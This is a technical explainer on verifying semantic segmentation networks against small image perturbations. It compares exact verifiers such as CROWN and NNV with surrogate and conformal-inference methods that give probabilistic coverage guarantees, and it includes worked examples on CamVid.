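# Surrogate models for verifying neural networks with many outputs

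## What is verified: inputs, outputs and reachable sets

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove how a trained network behaves when its input changes, usually by a small amount. A network that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it after someone alters a few pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Testing can find adversarial examples, but failing to find any does not prove that none exist. A verifier is a program that attempts the proof by computing bounds on the network's outputs that hold for a whole set of altered images.

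Most of this work has dealt with classifiers, which output one score for each of perhaps ten or a thousand categories. Semantic segmentation networks output far more scores because they assign every pixel of an image to a category, such as road or pavement in a driving system and lung or background in a medical one. Exact verification takes too much computation at that size. One alternative is to approximate the network with a surrogate, a function whose possible outputs the analyst already knows, and then account for the approximation error.

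### Logits and labels

The largest case in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) is CamVid, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. Each image has 720 rows and 960 columns of pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives about two million numbers. For every pixel it returns twelve raw scores, called logits, one for each class such as sky, tree, pedestrian or building. The total number of logits, n, is 720 × 960 × 12 = 8,294,400 per image.

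A pixel's label is the class with the highest logit. Hashemi and colleagues give the example of the pixel in row 111 and column 523, where sky scores 0.6923, tree 0.5236, building 0.1236 and pedestrian −1.236. Sky has the highest of the twelve scores, so the label is sky. Unlike probabilities, logits can be negative and need not add up to one. Adding the same amount to all twelve would not change the label, because it depends only on the gaps between them. Here the gap between sky and tree, the runner-up, is 0.1687. An alteration of the image changes this pixel's label if it raises the score of tree or any other class above that of sky.

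Let x be the image as a list of numbers, f the network, and y = f(x) the list of all the logits. Each y describes the complete segmentation of one image and is a point in n-dimensional space, where n is the number of logits. A space with eight million dimensions is hard to draw, but a two-dimensional drawing illustrates the idea well enough.

### The perturbation set

A proof needs an exact statement of which alterations it covers. The usual recipe starts from the original image and adds weighted "noise images", each of which describes one direction of change:

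$$x^{adv} = x + \sum_{i=1}^{r} \lambda(i)\, x_i^{noise}, \qquad \underline{\lambda}(i) \le \lambda(i) \le \overline{\lambda}(i)$$

The noise images and the bounds are fixed in advance, and each of the r coefficients λ(i) may take any value between its bounds. The perturbation set contains every image that the permitted coefficients can produce. Researchers call this an unknown-bounded attack because the analyst knows nothing about the attacker's coefficients except their bounds.

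*Benchmark* (Pal, Lee and Johnson), a set of test problems for verifiers, uses about the simplest kind of input set. Its noise image is −1 wherever the original pixel is brighter than 150 on the scale from 0 to 255, and 0 everywhere else. A single coefficient λ, which ranges from 1 − Δ to 1, multiplies the whole noise image, so a larger Δ gives a larger set. When Δ = 1, the set runs from the original image to one in which every bright pixel is one unit darker. A smaller Δ excludes the original image.

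Since r is 1 in that example, a single coefficient darkens all the bright pixels together, and the altered images lie on a straight line segment. Letting the pixels vary independently requires a separate coefficient for each. With one for each of the three colour channels of 41,472 pixels (6% of a CamVid image), r rises to 124,416, and the perturbation set is a box with that many dimensions.

Either way, the set contains only one street scene and its altered versions, so a proof about it does not cover the next frame of the film. The proof also covers only the changes that the noise images can express. Darkening is easy to write in this form, but a two-degree turn of the camera is not, because it moves the contents of the image instead of adding a weighted pattern to them.

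### Two kinds of reachable set

A verifier computes a reachable set, a region of the n-dimensional space of logits that contains all, or nearly all, of the network's outputs for images in the perturbation set. It cannot compute these outputs one by one because the perturbation set contains infinitely many images.

A worst-case reachable set R contains f(x) for every input x in the perturbation set I. In practice, R is nearly always larger than the set of outputs that occur, since a simple shape that surrounds a complicated one takes in some empty space. If no point of R gives a pixel a different label, no altered image in I can do so either. The amount by which R exceeds the set of outputs that occur is called conservatism. If R is too large, it contains outputs that never occur and in which labels change, so the proof fails even where the network is stable.

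The probabilistic form gives up "every". The analyst chooses a probability distribution over the perturbation set, for instance one that makes all permitted coefficients equally likely, and asks for a region that contains the output for an input drawn from that distribution with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This probability is the coverage. Since the analyst builds the region from a random sample of outputs, an unlucky sample can produce a region that is too small, and so the guarantee carries another probability, the confidence, that the sample gave at least the coverage claimed. In symbols,

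$$\Pr\big[\,\Pr[f(x) \in R] \ge 1-\epsilon\,\big] \ge \text{confidence}$$

where the inner probability concerns the new input and the outer one concerns the sample behind R. Both can come very close to one. With 200,000 sampled outputs, Hashemi and colleagues obtain a coverage above 0.9999 at a confidence above 0.999999. The event in the inner bracket concerns the whole output, all n logits together, so one stray logit out of eight million counts as a miss.

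A worst-case guarantee and a probabilistic one are different kinds of claim, even when the probability is close to 1. Suppose one altered image in a million makes the network label a patch of road as sky. A worst-case reachable set has to include that output, whereas a probabilistic set with a coverage of 0.9999 may leave it out and still be correct. This may be acceptable for random sensor noise, but an attacker would search for that image. The advantage of the probabilistic approach is that it only requires running the network many times. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the documentation for the Vanderbilt University group's verification software, describes worst-case analysis as suited to small and medium-sized networks and recommends probabilistic analysis for large ones where worst-case analysis is intractable.

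### What a pixel's status means

Eight million bounds are of little use by themselves, so the verifier compares the ranges that each pixel's logits can take within the reachable set and gives the pixel a status. A pixel is robust if its class in the original image has the highest logit throughout the set, and non-robust if one particular other class has the highest logit throughout. Otherwise its status is unknown.

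The sky pixel shows how the size of the reachable set affects the result. Suppose the set lets each of the pixel's logits move by up to 0.05 in either direction from its original value. Sky then stays above 0.64 and tree below 0.58, so the pixel is robust as long as the other classes stay lower. If the logits can move by up to 0.1, sky can fall to 0.59 and tree can rise to 0.62. The ranges now overlap, so the pixel becomes unknown even with the same network.

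VeriVITAL attributes the overlap in unknown pixels to over-approximation, meaning that the computed reachable set is larger than necessary. But a pixel is also unknown if its label changes for some of the altered images and not for others, and it would stay unknown however tight the analysis, at least under a worst-case guarantee. Pal and colleagues describe the status more neutrally, saying that the verifier cannot guarantee robustness and the pixel may or may not be robust. "Non-robust" is therefore a much stronger term here than in ordinary use, because it requires the label to change for every altered image rather than for a single successful attack.

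The surrogate method compares a pixel's label with the network's own label for the original image, so a robust pixel can still be mislabeled. For example, a pixel is robust if the network labels a pedestrian as a tree in the original image and in every altered version.

The robustness value summarises the image in one number, the percentage of its pixels whose label the verifier certifies not to change:

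$$RV = \frac{N_{robust}}{N_{pixels}} \times 100\%$$

*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) introduced the robustness value, the percentage of pixels that a verifier can prove robust under a given perturbation. A CamVid image has 691,200 pixels, so each percentage point is 6,912 pixels. Unknown pixels lower the value as much as non-robust ones do. With a worst-case reachable set, the value is therefore a lower bound on the true percentage of robust pixels, and a low value may reflect a fragile network or an imprecise verifier. With a probabilistic set, the value is subject to the set's coverage and confidence levels.

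The robustness value also does not account for how much of the image the attacker changed. Pal and colleagues therefore also report robustness sensitivity, the number of non-robust and unknown pixels divided by the number of attacked pixels. If darkening 100 pixels leaves 250 non-robust or unknown, the sensitivity is 2.5.

### Hulls, boxes and sums

Three pieces of geometry are enough to follow how the surrogate method builds its reachable set.

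The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of those points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The hull of two points is the segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle. If the points are nails in a board, their hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. The same definition applies in any number of dimensions, so t sampled outputs of a segmentation network have a convex hull in n dimensions.

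A hyper-rectangle is a box whose sides run parallel to the axes. In two dimensions it is an ordinary rectangle, in three a brick, and in n dimensions it amounts to a list of n intervals, one for each logit. Boxes are easy to store and to compute with. Their weakness is that they cannot express a connection between logits. Imagine that every alteration raises a pixel's sky and tree scores by the same amount, anywhere from 0 to 1, starting from 0.7 and 0.5. The outputs lie on a slanted segment, and sky leads by 0.2 all the way along. The smallest box around that segment lets sky run from 0.7 to 1.7 and tree from 0.5 to 1.5, and so it includes a corner with sky at 0.7 and tree at 1.5, an output that no altered image produces and in which tree wins. The convex hull of the outputs is the segment itself and has no such corner. (A verifier only profits from this if it compares the two scores jointly.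 One that reduces the hull to a separate interval for each logit is back to the box.)

The Minkowski sum, written ⊕, combines two sets by adding every point of one to every point of the other. For example, the sum of a triangle and a small square centred on zero is the area the square covers as its centre slides over every point of the triangle. This area is a somewhat larger triangle with blunted corners. Adding a box enlarges a set by a fixed margin along each axis but roughly keeps its shape.

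When the reachable set of the network f cannot be computed in practice, the surrogate method uses a surrogate g whose reachable set is known, for example because all of g's outputs lie inside a particular convex hull. The network's output is then f(x) = g(x) + q(x), where q = f − g is the error. To bound q(x), the analyst runs the network and the surrogate on random samples from the perturbation set, records the differences, and sizes a box that contains the error with a stated coverage and confidence. The Minkowski sum of the hull and this box contains the network's output with the same coverage and confidence. This guarantee holds whatever the surrogate's fidelity, meaning how close its outputs are to the network's. However, low fidelity makes the errors large and the box wide, which leaves many pixels unknown.

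### Where the method came from

Much of the work on verifying segmentation networks comes from VeriVITAL, Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt University. Tran, Johnson and colleagues introduced robustness verification for these networks in 2021. They analyzed the worst case, and one of their test datasets was M2NIST, whose small images each contain several handwritten digits. Networks for M2NIST output 59,136 logits per image, and networks for CamVid output about 140 times as many.

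The surrogate recipe originated separately, in the study of cyber-physical systems, where software controls a physical machine. Navid Hashemi and other colleagues fitted a surrogate to sampled trajectories of such a system, computed the surrogate's reachable set, and enlarged it with a box sized by conformal inference, a statistical technique that uses past samples to bound the next one. Hashemi, Johnson, Samuel Sasaki, Ipek Oguz and Meiyi Ma then applied the idea to segmentation in a NeurIPS 2025 paper. They write in the abstract that conformal inference uses data efficiently but tends to be overly conservative in high-dimensional spaces, a problem they set out to reduce. Their surrogate is a small neural network trained to imitate the large one on the perturbation set.

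Hashemi, Johnson and colleagues posted a second paper in September 2025 and revised it that November. It replaces the small trained network with a clipping block, which maps the original network's output to the nearest point of the convex hull of sampled outputs. The group has also added probabilistic verification to its software, and VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary* lists it among the additions in the 2026 release. The user supplies the perturbation set, the sampling distribution and the tolerated miss rate. The tool then trains a linear or small neural surrogate and returns an output set with its coverage guarantee.

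## Why many outputs make exact verification expensive

The surrogate method accepts a small probability of error because exact verification takes too much computation for large networks. Given enough time, an exact verifier, usually called complete, either proves that a property holds for the whole perturbation set or returns an altered image that violates it. Incomplete verifiers run faster but may return "unknown". Exact verification requires computation to handle the hidden neurons, even when the network has a single output, and additional computation that grows with the number of outputs.

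### Case splits on neurons

Most of these networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Its graph consists of two straight pieces. If a verifier can determine which piece applies to each neuron throughout the perturbation set, the network reduces to one linear function, whose extremes over a box are easy to compute. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, whose input is positive for some altered images and negative for others. Each can double the number of cases, so 20 unstable neurons produce up to 1,048,576 linear functions.

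Exact verifiers avoid most of these cases by branch and bound. They first compute rough bounds that cover all the cases together. If those bounds don't prove the property, they pick an unstable neuron, treat its two cases separately and compute new bounds for each, which are usually tighter because one fewer neuron is uncertain. They repeat this until they settle every branch or run out of time. In the worst case, the number of branches still grows exponentially. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, trace this to the paper on the Reluplex verifier, which proved that checking the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every problem in that class without exponential time.

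A network with few outputs can also be hard to verify exactly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SAT ReLU, a benchmark from an annual contest between verification tools. It converts random logical formulas into networks with one hidden layer and two outputs. A violating input exists if and only if some assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula, so the verifier has to solve the Boolean satisfiability problem.

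Timeouts on image classifiers support the same conclusion. For another benchmark in the contest, Konstantin Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that won in 2026, on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The highest timeout rate was 14.33%, for a classifier for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. On the corresponding network for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the verifier timed out on 4.01% of the images. The TinyImageNet images faced perturbations half as large, so the comparison is not clean, but at this scale having twenty times as many outputs clearly did not determine the difficulty.

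### Where the number of outputs enters

To certify every label in a CamVid image, a verifier has to show that each pixel's own class outscores the other eleven. The image has 691,200 pixels and 8,294,400 logits, so this takes 691,200 × 11 = 7,603,200 comparisons, while a ten-class classifier requires nine. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) states classifier robustness in the same form, with one inequality per rival class. How much computation the extra comparisons add depends on how the verifier computes its bounds.

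Bound propagation uses the ranges of a network's inputs to derive ranges for all later values. The version that requires the least computation keeps a separate range for each value, so it ignores how the values depend on each other. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, range from −1 to 1. Adding their sum and their difference gives 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but keeping separate ranges for the sum and the difference gives −4 to 4.

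CROWN, the technique at the core of alpha-beta-CROWN, avoids this error by working backwards. It starts from the quantity to bound, such as the score of sky minus the score of tree at one pixel, and rewrites it in terms of each earlier layer in turn until it has a linear function of the image. At each unstable ReLU, it replaces the bent graph with one straight line above it and one below. Each comparison needs one row of coefficients. At the image, a row has 2,073,600 entries, one for each colour value, and occupies 8.3 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. All 7,603,200 rows together would take 63 terabytes.

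A verifier can instead process a thousand rows at a time and discard them once it has computed their bounds. This saves memory but takes about 7,600 backward passes through the network instead of one. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier has to split neurons, which multiplies the number of passes. A pixel in the sky depends largely on different neurons than a pixel on the road, so each needs its own splits. Running time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons but only linearly with the number of comparisons, though here there are millions of comparisons.

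CROWN also needs bounds on the input to each hidden ReLU, because it uses them to set the straight lines that bound the ReLU's output. Computing accurate bounds takes a separate backward pass for each neuron. Segmentation networks output a detailed map of the image, so their hidden layers tend to be large too, which can require many of these passes.

More hardware helps only partly. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the calculation between two graphics processors (GPUs) in two ways. One scheme stores each layer's weights in pieces and leaves the bounds identical to the last bit, but each GPU still holds the full coefficient matrices, which have a row for every comparison. The other splits those matrices too and cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes in a test, but for some hidden neurons it falls back on the separate ranges, which take less computation. On a six-layer network for handwritten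 digits, its bounds differed from the single-GPU bounds by as much as 792.

NNV, the verifier from the VeriVITAL group, computes with whole sets. Its star sets describe a region as a centre point plus a weighted sum of direction vectors, with linear constraints on the weights:

$$z = c + V\alpha, \qquad C\alpha \le d$$

The perturbation set already has this form, with c as the original image, the columns of V as the noise images, and α as the coefficients λ. NNV passes the set through a linear layer exactly by multiplying c and V by the layer's weights and adding the layer's constant terms to c. At an unstable ReLU, it either splits the star in two or keeps a single, larger star with an additional entry in α. By the last layer, V has one row per logit and at least one column per perturbation coefficient.

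With 124,416 coefficients, the CamVid matrix has 8,294,400 × 124,416 entries, or about 1.03 trillion, which take 4.1 terabytes at four bytes each. If a single coefficient darkens all the bright pixels together, the same eight million logits need only 33 megabytes. Star sets therefore need a lot of memory for large outputs mainly when the perturbation has many independent coefficients.

The figure of 4.1 terabytes assumes that the program stores every entry. At the input, almost all of V is zero because each noise image changes one colour value, and a program need not store the zeros. But every convolution spreads a change to neighbouring pixels, so after enough layers one altered pixel affects a large part of the image. A program could also compute the last matrix in blocks and discard each block after use, which saves memory but doesn't change the amount of arithmetic.

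Computing the verdicts from the star set also takes time. For each comparison between two logits, the verifier solves a separate linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, to find the smallest possible gap between them. Solving 7,603,200 of these programs would take almost nine days on one processor core at a tenth of a second each, which would be fast for a problem with more than 100,000 variables.

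Hidden neurons also require linear programs, and the first work on segmentation networks concentrated on these rather than on the ones for outputs. In *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*, Tran and colleagues let the user choose what percentage of the linear programs to solve while building the reachable set. This greatly shortened verification for networks in which the ReLU layers took most of the time. They also found that segmentation networks with few ReLU layers were easier to verify. The outputs caused little trouble because the M2NIST images were small. Even with a separate coefficient for each of an image's 5,376 pixels, a star matrix for the 59,136 logits takes 1.3 gigabytes.

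### Merging the comparisons into one output

If the number of comparisons causes the extra cost, an obvious remedy is to merge them. For each comparison j, let m_j be the score of the rival class minus the score of the pixel's own class. All the labels are safe if every m_j is negative, or equivalently if the largest of them is:

$$v(x) = \max_{j} m_j(x) < 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in I$$

A verifier can append the calculation of v to the network and treat the result as a network with one output. Agate, a new entrant in the 2026 contest, similarly combines the network and all parts of the property into a single model. Its results are little evidence for or against this approach, because a late bug invalidated its counterexamples. Benchmark designers sometimes do something similar. One power-grid benchmark adds a component that calculates how far the network's predictions violate physical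 constraints, because the contest's specification language could not express the trigonometric functions involved.

But the verifier also has to analyse the maximum. Liu and colleagues give the identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, so each pairwise maximum needs one ReLU. Finding the maximum of 7,603,200 values takes 7,603,199 ReLUs, arranged in a tree 23 levels deep.

Many of the new neurons are unstable even when every label is safe. Suppose that two margins, a and b, each range from −3 to −1, so both comparisons are safe. Their difference ranges from −2 to 2, so the ReLU that compares them is unstable. CROWN's upper line for that ReLU is (a − b + 2)/2. Adding b gives an upper bound of (a + b)/2 + 1 for the maximum, which reaches 0 when both margins are −1, although the true maximum never exceeds −1. The verifier had already proved each comparison separately, but after the merger it cannot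 prove that the larger margin is negative without splitting the neuron.

The verifier could use a better rule for maxima and take the largest of the individual upper bounds, which is −1 in this example. But that requires an upper bound for each margin, which the extra layer was meant to avoid. The work has moved into the maximum, which requires either splitting new neurons or computing millions of individual bounds.

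A single output also gives only one verdict for the whole image, so if one of the 691,200 pixels is vulnerable, v can be positive and the image fails. Calculating a robustness value requires a verdict for each pixel. Each pixel would then need its own maximum, and the network would again have 691,200 outputs. Reducing the network to one output is more useful in the search for counterexamples, because an attack only has to push one number above zero.

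### What exact verifiers have handled

With fewer outputs, an exact verifier can check them all at once. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) does this for prototype networks at Airbus that predict the stress in parts of an aircraft structure from the loads on it. ("Surrogate" here means a network that replaces a slow physical simulation.) Each network has 216 inputs, two hidden layers of 165 ReLUs and 81 outputs. The verifier checks whether, when every load changes by up to 5%, each predicted stress stays within 5% of its original value, or within 1 if that value lies between −10 and 10.

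The exact solver handles all 81 outputs in one query. It uses two yes-or-no variables per output, one for a stress above the permitted range and one for a stress below it, and searches for an altered input that sets at least one of the 162 variables to yes. This is another form of the merged maximum, and it is computationally feasible at this size.

Ducoffe and colleagues first tried to attack each of 1,000 test points, then applied CROWN to the points that withstood the attacks, and sent only the unresolved points to the exact solver. For a network trained for two epochs, or passes through the training data, the attacks succeeded on 442 points, CROWN proved 554 stable, and the solver proved the last four. The run took 16.6 seconds on an Apple M2 Pro processor. A network trained for 500 epochs took 320 seconds, and the solver spent 307 of them on 23 points. The two networks have the same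 number of neurons and outputs, so the nearly twentyfold difference came from how training changed the weights. At 81 outputs, the hidden neurons still account for most of the verification time.

The 2026 contest included networks with far more than 81 outputs. On classifiers for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems within 100 seconds each, even though the benchmark's organisers had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. Another benchmark uses VGGNet-16, a classifier with 138 million parameters for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Its 18 problems allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

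The largest output that Ladner and colleagues describe comes from a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, which returns 125 × 13 × 13 = 21,125 numbers encoding 845 candidate boxes. The property being verified holds as long as at least one box still detects the object, so a proof can concentrate on one promising box and ignore the other 844. Segmentation, by contrast, requires a verdict at every pixel, and a CamVid network has about 390 times as many outputs as the simplified YOLO.

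In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, the paper that introduced the clipping block, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) applied two exact tools, alpha-beta-CROWN and NNV, to three segmentation networks. Both tools ran out of memory on all three, on a machine with 48 gigabytes of GPU memory, 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 112 processors. On the same machine, the sampling method took 18.3 minutes on average for the CamVid network.

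These failures do not show the effect of the output count alone. The table gives the size of the dense star matrix at the last layer for an attack that darkens 6% of the pixels.

| Network and images | Logits | Coefficients | Star matrix at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet2, retinal scans | 92,416 | 5,544 | 2.0 GB |
| UNet1, lung X-rays | 262,144 | 15,726 | 16.5 GB |
| BiSeNet, CamVid street scenes | 8,294,400 | 124,416 | 4.1 TB |

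NNV stores its star sets in ordinary memory, and only the CamVid matrix exceeds the 512 gigabytes available. Even with one coefficient per pixel, the matrices for the two smaller networks would take 34 and 275 gigabytes. Their hidden layers are a likelier cause of the failures, since networks of this type usually hold dozens of values per pixel at full resolution. BiSeNet may also have run out of memory before reaching the last layer. Hashemi and colleagues attribute the failures to the size of the models and the high perturbation levels, not specifically to the number of outputs.

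Sampling requires neither case splits nor a matrix of this kind. However, combining separate statistical bounds on eight million logits gives a weak guarantee, because the union bound adds up their error probabilities.

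## Bounding all outputs at once from samples

Conformal inference first reduces each sampled output to a single number, so it does not need to add up millions of error probabilities. The analyst sorts these numbers and picks one near the top as a threshold that a new output's number is unlikely to exceed. If the number is the largest deviation among all the logits, the threshold bounds every logit's deviation at once.

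### A threshold from sorted scores

The nonconformity score, R, is a number that measures how far an output lies from the value the analyst expects. To build a calibration set, the analyst draws m random inputs from the perturbation set, runs the network on each and computes the scores. The analyst then sorts the scores from smallest to largest, R₁ to R_m, and picks a rank l. The score at that rank, R_l, is the threshold. With m = 8,000 and l = 7,999, the threshold is the second-largest score.

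Now draw one more input from the same distribution. Its score and the m calibration scores make m + 1 independent draws, and nothing distinguishes the new one from the rest. If ties cannot occur, the new score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 positions in the sorted list. In l of those positions it stays below the threshold, so

$$\Pr[R^{new} \le R_l] = \frac{l}{m+1}$$

In the example, this is 7,999/8,001, or about 0.99975. The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it holds for any distribution of scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the technique to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998, and related ideas to Samuel Wilks's work on tolerance limits in 1941.

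The probability l/(m + 1) is an average over all possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that this average still allows an unusual calibration set whose threshold fails on nearly all later inputs. The confidence accounts for that risk.

### Confidence in one calibration set

Once the calibration scores are fixed, the coverage of the threshold R_l is the probability that a new score is at most R_l. Suppose the scores have a continuous distribution, and let d be the value that a single score exceeds with probability ε. Although d is unknown, the coverage is less than 1 − ε exactly when R_l < d. This happens when at least l of the m scores are below d, or equivalently, when at most m − l are above it.

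Each calibration score exceeds d with probability ε, independently of the others. The number that do so therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The chance of a bad calibration set is

$$\Pr[\text{coverage} < 1-\epsilon] = \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(m,\epsilon) \le m-l] = \sum_{j=0}^{m-l} \binom{m}{j}\epsilon^j(1-\epsilon)^{m-j}$$

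and the confidence is one minus this sum. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved the result and showed that it is exact for continuous scores. If scores can tie, the chance of failure is at most this large.

Hashemi and colleagues write the same confidence as 1 − betacdf₁₋ε(l, m + 1 − l), where betacdf is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution. The two forms agree because replacing each score with the probability that a random score falls below it gives m numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage of R_l is the l-th smallest of these numbers, which follows a beta distribution with parameters l and m + 1 − l.

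For the CamVid network, Hashemi and colleagues use m = 8,000, l = 7,999 and ε = 0.001. The threshold fails if no more than one score lies above the cutoff:

$$0.999^{8000} + 8000 \times 0.001 \times 0.999^{7999} \approx 0.00033 + 0.00268 = 0.0030$$

The confidence is therefore 0.997. On average, eight of the 8,000 scores lie above the cutoff, so a set with at most one score above it is rare.

An average coverage of 0.999 requires only rank 7,993, since 7,993/8,001 just exceeds 0.999. But at that rank the threshold fails whenever at most seven scores lie above the cutoff, which happens for about 45% of calibration sets. Using rank 8,000, the largest score, would cut the failure probability to about 0.03%, but it would also raise the threshold and enlarge the reachable set.

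The same formula gives a different answer from the published one for the experiment on Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes. There m = 921, l = 920 and ε = 0.01, and the failure probability is

$$0.99^{921} + 921 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{920} \approx 0.00010 + 0.00089 = 0.00098$$

This makes the confidence 0.999, but Hashemi and colleagues list 0.997, as they do for their other three datasets. About 800 samples would have been enough for 0.997. With the second-largest score as the threshold, 920 is the smallest number of calibration samples that reaches 0.999, so 0.999 was probably the target and 0.997 a copying error. The error is harmless because the true guarantee is stronger than the published one.

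The table also includes the 100,000-sample example from the VeriVITAL documentation and the 200,000-sample setting from the first segmentation paper by Hashemi and colleagues.

| m | l | ε | Average number of scores above the cutoff | Failure probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 921 | 920 | 0.01 | 9.21 | 0.00098 | 0.999 |
| 8,000 | 7,999 | 0.001 | 8 | 0.0030 | 0.997 |
| 100,000 | 99,999 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.00050 | 0.9995 |
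| 200,000 | 199,998 | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.00000046 | 0.9999995 |

The confidence depends almost entirely on the product mε and on how many top scores the analyst ignores. Making ε ten times smaller at the same confidence takes about ten times as many samples.

The derivation treats l and ε as constants, so the analyst has to fix both before seeing the calibration scores. An analyst who sees a large jump between the scores at ranks 7,995 and 7,996 and then chooses the lower rank cannot use the formula. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, found this mistake in published work on the safety of control systems.

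Coppola and Mazo also give an example in which the theorem holds but means less than it seems to. The score is 1 for an unsafe outcome and 0 for a safe one, and the threshold is the smaller of two calibration scores. If both samples are unsafe, the threshold is 1 and the prediction set contains every outcome, so it always has full coverage. Otherwise the set contains only the safe outcomes. When unsafe outcomes are more frequent than ε, only the sets containing every outcome reach the required coverage, and the guarantee holds because those sets occur often enough. An analyst who gets the set of safe outcomes therefore cannot conclude that the system is probably safe. For yes-or-no properties, they recommend an ordinary confidence interval for a proportion. Segmentation outputs allow a graded score, with which every calibration set gives a bounded region, so none of the confidence comes from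 sets that contain every outcome. The confidence still describes how often the procedure succeeds over many calibration sets.

### One score for the whole output

The score still has to condense 8,294,400 logits into one number. Hashemi and colleagues first run the network on t other random inputs, which give the training outputs y₁ to y_t. These supply a centre and a scale for each logit k:

$$c(k) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} y_j(k), \qquad \tau_k = \max\Big(\tau^*, \max_j |y_j(k) - c(k)|\Big)$$

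The centre is the mean of the training outputs, and τ_k is the largest distance from that mean among them. The small constant τ* prevents division by zero if a logit never moved. It equals one hundred-thousandth of the average deviation over all logits and training outputs. The score of a calibration output y is its largest scaled deviation:

$$R = \max_{k=1,\dots,n} \frac{|y(k) - c(k)|}{\tau_k}$$

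For example, with just two logits, the centres might be 0.69 for sky and 0.52 for tree, and the scales 0.04 and 0.10. An output with sky at 0.72 and tree at 0.46 deviates from the centres by 0.03 and 0.06. Dividing by the scales gives 0.75 and 0.60, and the score is the larger value, 0.75. Sky determines the score, although tree moved further, because sky moved further relative to its usual range.

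The largest number in a list is at most R_l exactly when every number in the list is. Therefore

$$R \le R_l \iff |y(k) - c(k)| \le \sigma_k \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad \sigma_k = \tau_k R_l$$

The condition on the right describes a box with centre c and half-width σ_k in logit k. In the two-logit example, a threshold of 1.2 gives half-widths of 0.048 and 0.12. The two conditions are equivalent, so the box contains the whole output with the same coverage and confidence that the threshold has for the score. Neither the coverage nor the confidence depends on n. Hashemi and colleagues call this the naive technique because it uses no surrogate, and the box it produces is the plain box.

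The formula for c in the appendix of the clipping-block paper omits the division by t, although the text beside it describes c as the average. The guarantee would still hold if c were the sum, because the ranking argument works for any c and τ that the analyst fixes before calibration, but the box would be too wide to be useful. With 4,000 training outputs and a logit that stays near 0.7, the sum is about 2,800, and the interval for that logit would run from about 0 to about 5,600.

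The calibration outputs must be separate from the training outputs. Every training output has a score of at most 1, because τ_k is at least as large as any deviation among them. Calibrating on the same outputs would therefore give a threshold of at most 1 for any network, and the new output's score would no longer be exchangeable with the calibration scores.

A new output leaves the box that the training outputs span if it deviates further than all t of them in at least one logit. The probability of this is only about 1/(t + 1) for a single logit, but an output has millions of logits, so it can easily happen in one of them. If the logits varied independently, a new CamVid output would deviate further than all 4,000 training outputs in about 2,000 logits on average, and it would almost never stay inside the box. If the logits were perfectly correlated, it would leave the box only about once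 in 4,000 draws. Real outputs lie somewhere between these cases. The analyst doesn't need to know where, because the threshold R_l measures how much the training box has to grow, by the same factor in every direction, to hold nearly all new outputs.

In the clipping-block experiments, t is half of m, so each image takes 4,000 training runs and 8,000 calibration runs of the network. VeriVITAL identifies the calibration runs, which the user must repeat for every new image, as the main computational burden. Memory is less of a problem because the program can score each output as it arrives and then discard it, which leaves 8,000 numbers to sort. Storing 8,000 CamVid outputs would take 265 gigabytes.

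### What separate bounds would need

A more obvious method sets a separate threshold for each logit and combines the results. The union bound provides the combination. If P₁ to P_n are statements such as "logit k stays in its interval", then

$$\Pr[P_1 \wedge \dots \wedge P_n] \ge 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(1 - \Pr[P_k]\big)$$

If each of 8,294,400 logits has a miss probability of 0.001, the miss probabilities sum to about 8,294 and the lower bound is about −8,293. A probability is never negative, so this bound guarantees nothing.

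To certify a joint coverage of 0.999, the analyst has to divide the permitted miss probability of 0.001 among the logits (the Bonferroni correction), which leaves each with about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even if the bound is the largest of m calibration scores, the average miss probability is 1/(m + 1), so the method needs 8.3 billion samples to meet the target on average. Meeting it with a confidence of 0.997 takes about 48 billion samples for a single logit. The chances of an unlucky calibration set also add up over the logits, so a joint confidence of 0.997 takes about 180 billion. At a hundred runs per second, running the network on 48 billion samples would take 15 years.

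The union bound requires so many samples because it covers the worst case, in which no two logits ever leave their intervals on the same input. In a segmentation network, logits usually leave their intervals together, since an alteration that disturbs one pixel tends to disturb its neighbours. With the maximum score, an altered image counts as a single miss however many of its logits leave their intervals.

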